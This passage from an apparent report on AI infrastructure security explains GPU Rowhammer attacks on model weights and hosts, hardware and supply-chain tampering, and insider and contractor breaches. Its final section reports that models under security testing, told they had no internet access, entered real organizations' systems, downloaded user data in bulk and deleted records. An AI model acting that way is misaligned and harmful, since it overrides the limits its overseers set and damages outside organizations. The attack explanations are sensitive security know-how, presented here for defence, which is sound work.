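The researchers tried four bit flips on five well-known models that stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. They made up to 50 attempts per model with each flip, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. Two of the flips had almost no effect, but the other two ruined all five models. In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, while random guessing among the models' 1,000 categories would score about 0.1%. On average, it took eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

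### Why one bit can ruin a model

The two harmful flips hit a different part of the number from the two harmless ones. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If E is the exponent and F is the fraction, both read as whole numbers, the value is normally:

±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Changing the first of those five bits gives 11110, which is 30. The number is now 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times as large. The other bits do much less:

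| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

Most weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies all but the very smallest of these weights by 65,536. A memory cell that can flip only from 1 to 0 can't cause this increase, because the bit is already 0.

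Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs of 0.1, and its weights are all 0.05 or smaller. Together they can contribute at most 5. If one weight becomes 32,768, that weight alone contributes about 3,277, and the other inputs hardly matter. The effect carries through the later layers, so the model may give the same answer whatever the image shows. The calculation can also fail outright. The largest finite number in the standard 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504, so multiplying this weight by an input of 2 gives a result too big to store, which becomes infinity.

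Networks that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are still vulnerable to bit flips, although the format limits how far one flip can move a weight. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack in which three flips reduced the test score of an 8-bit version of the language model Llama 3 from 67.3% to 0%, and *SBFA* (2025) presents one that needs a single flip. Both attacks require flipping particular bits, but a Rowhammer attacker can flip only those in memory cells that happen to be weak.

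The hospital team couldn't detect a flipped weight by checking its model file, because the flip changes only the copy in GPU memory and leaves the file's hash unchanged. Restarting the program would reload clean weights. The team could also run a few slides with known answers through the model every hour, as long as some of them contain cancer. If 90% of routine slides are healthy, a ruined model that always outputs "no cancer" is still right 90% of the time.

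### What the attacker needs, and what error correction costs

GPUHammer works only if the attacker and the victim share a GPU and their data is in the same memory bank. Some cloud services let customers take turns on a GPU, often for a quarter of a second at a time, while each customer's data stays in memory. A quarter of a second is about ten refresh periods, which is long enough to flip a bit. The attack also relied on a memory manager that immediately reassigns released memory to the next program. Some Nvidia GPUs can be divided so that each customer gets separate memory, which would prevent this attack.

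The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. Nvidia's version appears to use one check byte for each group of 16 bytes. The GPU can find and correct a single flipped bit in a group, but if two flip, it can only detect the error.

ECC takes up about 6% of the A6000's memory, or 3 GB of its 48 GB. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. A 10% slowdown would add nearly five hours to a two-day training run, which the hospital team could easily accept. A cloud company that sells GPU time by the hour has more reason to leave ECC off. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025) recommends ECC for its GDDR6 cards too, although the researchers had attacked only an Nvidia card.

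### From damaged weights to control of the machine

Three more attacks became public in April 2026. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came from teams working independently, and both gave the attacker control of the host computer. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both attacks require it to be off, as it is by default on many computers.

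*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the third attack, which works even with the IOMMU on. All three attacks target page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory and so keep programs apart. A GPU stores these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can change them. In GPUBreach, the attacker flips a bit so that an entry in their own page table points to another page table. They can then edit that second table to give themselves access to all of the GPU's memory.

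Lin and colleagues used this to copy the weights of a running language model and to recover secret encryption keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that does much of a network's arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of the same five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. Checking the weights in memory would not reveal the change, because the weights were still correct.

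The attacker took over the host through Nvidia's driver, which accepted dozens of values from the GPU without checking them, including the length of a message. A false length made the driver write past the end of the memory it had set aside, which let the attacker gain full administrator rights. The IOMMU didn't prevent this because the driver has to share some memory with the GPU to work.

GPUBreach therefore matters even to people who don't share a GPU. If the hospital's own server had a vulnerable card with ECC off, a malicious package like the fake torchtriton could use Rowhammer to take control of the whole machine.

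### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

ECC stopped all of these attacks, and Nvidia recommended turning it on. But *GPUBreach* found that two cloud providers had it off by default, and in August 2026 *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was no longer enough.

Earlier attacks opened all their rows about equally often, including decoy rows that served only to draw the memory's defence away from the target. GPUThor spends far more of its time on the rows next to the target. The researchers found that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, the short gaps between refresh commands, so they could hammer those rows heavily for several intervals and add decoys when needed. They also found a way to stop the GPU from merging repeated reads of the same row.

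The flip counts below are for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per GB | What the attacker could do | Shown with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruin a model's accuracy | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control the host if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control the host even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control the host if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control the host or crash the GPU | Yes |

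With ECC off, taking over a computer through an A6000 took 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's pattern and 1.1 minutes using GPUThor's.

So many bits flip that two or three are sometimes in the same 16-byte group. With ECC on, the researchers hammered four banks and caused 94 double errors and one triple error. A double error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. An attacker could cause one about every hour, which would make long training runs very difficult unless the team saved its progress often.

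The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs after a double error. During that time the attacker can use the damaged page table, and can take over the host if the IOMMU is off. A triple error is worse because the check bits make it look like a single error. The GPU wrongly flips a fourth bit, reports that it corrected the error and keeps running, and the attacker can then take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and using them took less than two minutes.

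The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover worked on four types of card, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

GPUThor caused no bit flips on several other cards, including Nvidia's L4, L40 and A30. GPUHammer had caused none on the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU. These cards may resist Rowhammer, or they may need a different hammering pattern. After all, the A6000 looked only slightly vulnerable in 2025.

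Nvidia recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, passed this advice on to its members. A driver update alone can't fix the problem. Monitoring helps because an attacker will usually cause many correctable flips before a triple flip, although the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

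All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and there is no well-documented public case of a criminal using Rowhammer on a GPU. An attacker who can already run code on a badly protected cluster has easier options, as the ShadowRay attacks showed. The hospital team can take the simple precaution of renting a whole GPU of a type with no known flips, and it should ask the provider whether ECC and the IOMMU are on.

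### Hardware that someone altered before delivery

Rowhammer exploits an accidental weakness in genuine chips. An attacker could also alter hardware before the buyer receives it, by adding a circuit to a chip, changing a device's firmware or tampering with a server's management controller.

In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a malicious circuit about the size of a single logic gate. Each time a program switched a particular wire, the circuit stored a little charge. Enough rapid switching fully charged the circuit, which then gave the program administrator rights. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to trigger it. This showed that a chip factory could add a backdoor that its customer would struggle to find. Nobody has publicly documented such a circuit in a commercial AI chip.

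In the best-known alleged case, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server circuit boards made by Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

The evidence for tampering during shipping is better. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing surveillance tools and sending it on. An attacker who does this needs access to the shipment but not to the factory.

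Firmware is easier to change than a circuit. Lin and colleagues mention two earlier laboratory attacks on computers through connected devices. Thunderclap used a specially built device that could take control of the computer even with the IOMMU on. In Thunderspy, attackers with physical access rewrote the firmware of the controller for a high-speed port. A GPU with malicious firmware could probably exploit Nvidia's driver in the same way as GPUBreach, without flipping any bits. Having the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, as the researchers propose, would help against both attacks.

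A management controller is a small separate computer inside a server. Administrators use it to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main computer is off. An attacker who controls it can do the same, and reinstalling the operating system won't remove them.

Attackers have compromised server management controllers in practice. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz reported malware in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard servers. The malware erased the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting to administrators that the updates had succeeded. In June 2025, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them into MegaRAC, management software used by many server makers, without a password. The known attacks in both cases were on servers already in use, so they are evidence of a weak component rather than of tampering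 before delivery.

A hospital can't examine its chips, but it can buy from an authorized seller, install signed firmware as soon as the server arrives, and keep the management controller on a separate network that only administrators can reach. The separate network would also protect the hospital from most attacks on a controller that had not been tampered with before delivery.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

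Signed firmware protects a buyer from people who tamper with the manufacturer's product. It is no help if the buyer suspects the manufacturer.

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier. CTV News reported that the regulator told the company to explain the risks and hand over supporting material.

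Accounts differ on how much the regulator alleged. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the regulator said the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and remote-shutdown technology built into the chip. The statement is more cautious as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In that version, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that US experts considered Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies "already mature". That does not necessarily mean the H20 contains them, and the passage cites no examination of the chip.

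The worry had a basis in US politics. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to carry tracking technology. The bill also left room for stronger measures later, such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, it went further and argued that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". This answered the US lawmakers as well as the Chinese regulator.

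A buyer could test for some of this. A GPU normally communicates with the outside world through its server, so the buyer could record the server's network traffic and look for unexplained messages. The buyer could also keep the server off the internet, which would block most tracking and remote commands. But it would be much harder to rule out a shutdown triggered by a set date or a particular pattern of data.

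A buyer who takes a chip apart destroys it, learns little about the next one, and has no original design to compare it with. Remote attestation would only confirm that the chip was running Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia could let an independent laboratory inspect its designs and source code, at the risk of exposing trade secrets. The laboratory would still have to verify that the chips on sale match what it inspected.

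## Employees and open-source maintainers

Security teams call someone who misuses legitimate access an "insider". An insider can be an employee, or a volunteer who has earned the right to change an open-source project. For example, an engineer with a login to a GPU cluster can damage the work on it without using a hardware attack such as Rowhammer. Hashes, signatures and isolated machines mostly keep strangers out, so they do much less against a person the organization has chosen to let in.

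### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with AI model training (Fortune, 2024). The company rejected rumours that the damage ran to millions of dollars and involved thousands of GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

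ByteDance then sued the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that Tian tampered with a project's code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. ByteDance says this disrupted one research project in its commercial technology team but no official projects or other business. It is seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but a claim this large against an intern is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). A Beijing court had accepted the case by late November 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. No ruling has been widely reported since, so the sabotage remains an allegation.

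Almost all public information about the damage comes from ByteDance, which had reasons to understate it to customers and overstate it in court. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $1.1 million claim would rent 1,000 GPUs for about 23 days, but it may also cover staff time and delays, so its size doesn't establish the extent of the damage.

Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognize because training runs often fail or slow down for innocent reasons, such as an overheated GPU, a faulty network link, or a learning rate that an engineer set too high. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours.

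Suppose 10% of a team's runs normally fail, and a saboteur ruins one in ten of the others. The failure rate rises to 19%, so in 20 runs the team should expect about four failures instead of two. But a team with no saboteur has a 13% chance of seeing four or more failures in 20 runs, so four failures would be weak evidence of sabotage. Poor results are even harder to interpret than crashes, because nobody knows in advance how well a new idea should work, so a researcher whose sabotaged experiment scores badly will probably conclude that the idea was bad.

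A team can investigate a slowdown by rerunning an old job whose speed and results it already knows, using a saved copy of the job's code and packages. If the old job is now slow too, the problem is probably in the shared machines. If it runs normally, the problem is more likely in the newer code. Neither result shows that anyone acted on purpose. To investigate that, the team needs a record of who changed what and when, which it won't have if people can edit shared code directly on the cluster.

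### The theft of Google's infrastructure secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs GPUs in its data centres. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to prosecutors' figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets among them concerned infrastructure rather than model weights. They covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

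The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's controls, including two-factor authentication, logs of file transfers, software to detect data leaving the network, and limits on which employees could open the most sensitive documents. Ding's job gave him permission to read those documents. He copied their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. According to The Wire China, a Google security engineer testified that this removed the authors' identifiers and the original folder names, which the company's detection software relied on.

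In December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted all of its confidential information. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. While Ding was in China, his intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in California so that Ding seemed to be at work there.

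Ding resigned on December 26. Within days, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented his own AI startup, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his history and found the first uploads, by then 19 months old. Google's monitoring had missed most of the theft until the tip arrived, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it.

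A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. But the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from months after the uploads that prosecutors had called theft.

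The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

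It is unclear how much anyone gained from the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent them to anybody, and a defence expert doubted that they were enough to copy Google's system. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Despite this disorganization, Ding got past Google's monitoring for a year and a half.

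### The contributor who took over XZ

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful fixes and eventually gained enough control to publish a backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is, or whether the name belongs to one person or a group. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) by Russ Cox, a software engineer.

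| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless fix |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names complain that the project is too slow and needs a new maintainer |
| June 2022 | Collin writes that Jia Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly to the project's code |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
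| February 24, 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
| March 9, 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor |
| March 28, 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, reports the backdoor privately |
| March 29, 2024 | Freund makes it public |

The complaints in 2022 came from "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens". Kumar objected that Jia Tan's work wasn't being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of the fixes. When Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems, Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. Many of the e-mail addresses in the campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, also treats the messages as social engineering, an attack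 that works by manipulating people.

The attacker used XZ to target SSH, the program that controls remote logins, including those to GPU servers. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three widely used versions of Linux, had changed their SSH server so that it indirectly loaded XZ's library, which made the compression tool a transitive dependency of SSH. The backdoor checked for a hidden command at the start of an SSH connection and let the sender run anything on the machine without logging in.

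Most of the malicious code was in compressed test files, which a reviewer can't read as text. The project already had many files like this. The script that activated the code was in the archive Jia Tan published for each release, but not in the public repository. Comparing the two would have shown the extra script, but release archives normally contain additional build scripts, so it didn't look suspicious. Building XZ straight from the repository would have left the script out, and the operating systems Arch Linux and Haiku switched to doing this after the attack.

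Freund found the backdoor after noticing during speed tests that failed SSH logins used too much processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), also mentions errors from a memory-checking tool. Jia Tan had already rewritten the malicious files to remove such errors, explaining the change as a way to make the test files reproducible.

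The malicious versions had reached Debian's testing branch and the beta of Fedora 40. A hospital server running a stable version of Ubuntu wouldn't have received them, but Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1 on the same day Freund privately reported the problem. The first malicious release had been public for almost five weeks by then, so the one-week cooldown that would have stopped the torchtriton attack would not have stopped this one.

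### Stealing a maintainer's access

Attackers usually need a maintainer's access to hijack a trusted open-source package. Jia Tan spent over two years earning such access, but an attacker can sometimes steal it in a day. In August 2026, Amazon attributed a surge of attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group known as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). The group hid malware in trusted packages and used generative AI to help disguise it.

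Attackers can also hold stolen access for months before using it. In October 2026, an attacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace release files for the command-line tool of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, with malware that steals secrets. Attackers had compromised the account in March, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*. Researchers linked this attack to a different campaign, GlassWorm.

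A hardware security key protects a maintainer whose password has been stolen, because the attacker doesn't have the key. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was using their own account. Vetting is meant to catch dishonest people, so it doesn't help when an attacker compromises an honest one. Even a perfect background check on the OVHcloud developer would have found nothing wrong.

### Limits on access and second reviewers

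Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. It would have been least useful against Ding, whose work required access to many of the secrets he took. It is more useful against sabotage, because an intern who can change only their own copy of the training code can't easily spoil a colleague's training run.

Strict limits on access slow researchers down. If 50 researchers each wait half an hour for permission twice a week, their laboratory loses 50 hours of work a week. People may also start sharing accounts to avoid the delay, and the logs would then no longer show who did what. Strict limits are therefore easier to justify for publishing keys, finished weights and shared training code than for everyday experiments.

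Requiring a second person to approve changes would have made Jia Tan's attack harder. As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). But Collin was the only obvious reviewer, and he may have missed a related trick in February 2024, when a change by Jia Tan disabled one of XZ's security features through a tiny typing error. The project's records list Collin as the person who committed that change. A second approval also gives little protection if one attacker controls both accounts, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

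On the hospital team, a second engineer could read every change to the code that calculates the loss or prepares a release. This might take an hour or two a week. Reviewing every abandoned experiment would take far longer and add very little protection.

### Monitoring employees

Google already collected more data than people could examine. Its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, according to The Wire China. If an automatic rule flagged one event in a thousand, security staff would have to check 6,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

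Counting uploads might have worked better than trying to recognize confidential text. Ding converted and uploaded 129 files on one day in May 2022. A rule that flagged large batches of uploads to personal accounts wouldn't have needed the labels that his copying removed. Some employees would trigger the rule by uploading family photos, but checking a few large batches is easier than checking thousands of single files.

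Google had an alert for employees whose badge and computer seemed to be in different places, but it failed to catch Ding. His intern testified that colleagues often scanned badges for each other after Google tightened its office-attendance rules in 2023. When many employees do this for harmless reasons, a mismatch is poor evidence of theft, which makes the alert less useful.

Logs also intrude on employees' privacy, because they can reveal where people are, when they work and which personal accounts they use. In Ding's case, the same Notes app held work documents and a summary of a self-help book. Deleting logs sooner would reduce the intrusion but also destroy evidence. If Google had kept upload records for only a year, it would have lost those for nearly 600 documents that Ding uploaded in the summer of 2022. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records longer but require a specific reason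 and a second person's approval before anyone searches one employee's history.

### Vetting and suspicion by nationality

Background checks, which look for past misconduct, wouldn't have helped much in these cases. Ding had worked for two established chip companies, and the uploads began three years after Google hired him. According to Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, the ByteDance intern was a talented researcher who co-wrote a paper that won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Open-source projects can rarely check volunteers at all. Many contributors have good reasons to hide their names, and an attacker with a government's help could probably supply a convincing passport.

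Vetting can also turn into suspicion of everyone from one country. Suppose 5,000 of a company's employees were born in China and two of them are stealing. Investigating all 5,000 would subject 4,998 innocent people to suspicion and miss every thief born elsewhere. The company would also find it harder to hire and keep good researchers.

This worry has a history in US law enforcement. The first Trump administration's China Initiative included mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 also reports that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

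US prosecutors also pursue similar thefts that have no link to China. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project and became an executive at Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020 for stealing a trade secret, according to the US Department of Justice. A theft charge against Ding would therefore have been plausible whatever his nationality. Only the espionage charges, which depended on the Chinese connection, failed.

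A company can watch for suspicious conduct instead. Ding uploaded large batches of files, took an undeclared job with another company and had somebody else scan his badge. All of this would be worth investigating in any employee. Rules based on where employees travel are harder to judge. Google limits network access for staff who travel to China. This is a sensible precaution against theft abroad, but it affects people with family there more than others, and it didn't stop Ding's uploads from China in December 2023. Lending a laptop with little data on it to everyone who travels to a high-risk country would protect the company without singling out individuals.

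### Support for maintainers

XZ's users could have made Collin harder to pressure by paying for some of his time, or by paying an established company to review releases. A cloud provider that runs XZ on thousands of machines can easily afford a part-time reviewer. But there are far too many small packages for anyone to fund them all, and even with funding it would be hard to know whom to trust, since Jia Tan looked like exactly the sort of help an exhausted maintainer needs.

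A new maintainer could start with permission to review and test changes but not to publish releases, and get more only after a second known person agrees. This is slow, and some good volunteers would give up. It would also have left Collin doing most of the work for longer, unless somebody paid for help.

The hospital team can't support every project it depends on, but it can report problems clearly, offer fixes, and avoid demanding faster releases from people who work for free. Complaints like Kumar's are common in open-source projects, which probably made the fake ones easier to believe.

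## Contractors shared by several AI companies

AI companies share their plans, data and unreleased models with outside firms. These firms often work for several competing AI companies at once, so a single theft or mistake at one firm can affect all of its clients.

Much of what AI companies buy is training material written by experts. A doctor might write a hard question about drug interactions and a marking scheme listing what a good answer should mention. The company has its model answer the question many times, scores each answer with the marking scheme, and adjusts the model to score higher. Labelling, such as picking the better of two answers, needs less writing.

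AI companies also pay security firms to test models before release. A firm builds a simulated computer network, hides information in it, and checks whether the model can break in and find it. The AI company usually switches off some of the safeguards it builds into released models, because the test is meant to measure what the model could do without them.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Around March 31, 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by that month's attack on LiteLLM, and said it had moved quickly to contain the incident.

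Lapsus$, a hacking group known for tricking people into giving up their logins, claimed on its website to have Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. TechInformed reports that a Mercor spokesperson wouldn't say whether the incident was connected to these claims, or whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

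A different group, TeamPCP, reportedly carried out the LiteLLM attack. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz think TeamPCP had recently started working with Lapsus$. That would explain how Lapsus$ got into Mercor, but it is an inference.

The size of the theft is also uncertain. Lapsus$ first claimed hundreds of gigabytes, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Later reports put the total at about four terabytes: 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and roughly 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents. These figures are less well established than their appearance in court papers suggests. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, shows that one complaint took them from press reports, which relied partly on the hackers.

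Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action on April 1 on behalf of more than 40,000 people, accusing Mercor of failing to protect them from identity theft. The exposed data may include the names and Social Security numbers of current and former contractors and customers. Three weeks later, Bindley (2026), in *USA*, counted at least seven class actions. The lawsuits allege that the breach also exposed facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Some of their complaints concern Mercor's own practices, such as monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

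| Link in the chain | Who says so | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Lapsus$ has Mercor's data | Lapsus$, which published samples | Claimed |
| Lapsus$ got in through TeamPCP | Security researchers | Suspected |
| The data includes contractors' identity documents | The hackers and the plaintiffs | Claimed |
| The data includes AI companies' training methods | Press reports | Possible |
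| Meta paused its work with Mercor | Press reports | Reported, without public comment from Meta |

### What the AI companies may have lost

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and OpenAI investigated the breach without pausing its projects. According to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Wired, the companies were worried about more than the finished training data because Mercor may also have held their criteria for choosing data, instructions to labellers and parts of their training strategy.

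A rival could learn a lot from this material. An order for thousands of questions about tax law, for example, would show that a company wanted its model to improve in that subject, and the marking schemes would show what it counted as a good answer. But a data supplier would normally see the instructions and finished questions, and probably not the training code or model weights. The information also goes out of date quickly as companies change their methods. No AI company seems to have publicly confirmed that its methods leaked, so the loss could be anything from nothing to several companies' current plans.

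The breach doesn't seem to have stopped Mercor's growth. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in early talks to raise money at twice its October 2025 valuation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers, though Mercor had reportedly lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

### One configuration error at Irregular

Irregular, a security company with about 50 employees and offices in Israel and the US, tests unreleased models for several of the largest AI companies. In some of its tests, the models were supposed to have no internet access and were told in their instructions that they had none. But a configuration error left the connection open, and models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the systems of real organizations.

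The public learned about this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, which leads Anthropic to review its own tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic finds three incidents in Irregular's tests |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models |
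| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident with its Muse Spark 1.1 model |
| August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| September 9 | Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January |
| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents, from May |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model got into an outside organization's systems. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its supplier and says neither company knew the internet connection was open. OpenAI (2026) also described a misconfigured test environment and said one of its models had exploited a real website.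 Meta's spokesperson named the supplier, saying that an error by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Google was the last to comment, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the company had contacted the affected organizations and worked with its partner on changes to the tests. Irregular said it had told the relevant AI companies in late July, about seven weeks earlier.

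Later accounts sometimes described more serious harm than the first ones. In July, Anthropic described its most serious case as access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had also missed the January incident because its first search left out some test runs that turned out to have internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing, and found no other case as serious.

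### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. In that scenario, the engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. Anthropic, however, wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, though the internet connection may have been a problem common to all of them.

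Irregular also wrote that it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented. Google did not comment until several weeks later, so readers in August could reasonably have concluded that only three companies were involved.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. Adding up the companies' figures doesn't reliably count the affected organizations, because models from different companies may have reached the same one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, warned that Irregular's assurance about customers' data could mislead people. Irregular said it had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data, but its customers are the AI companies, not the organizations whose systems the models entered.

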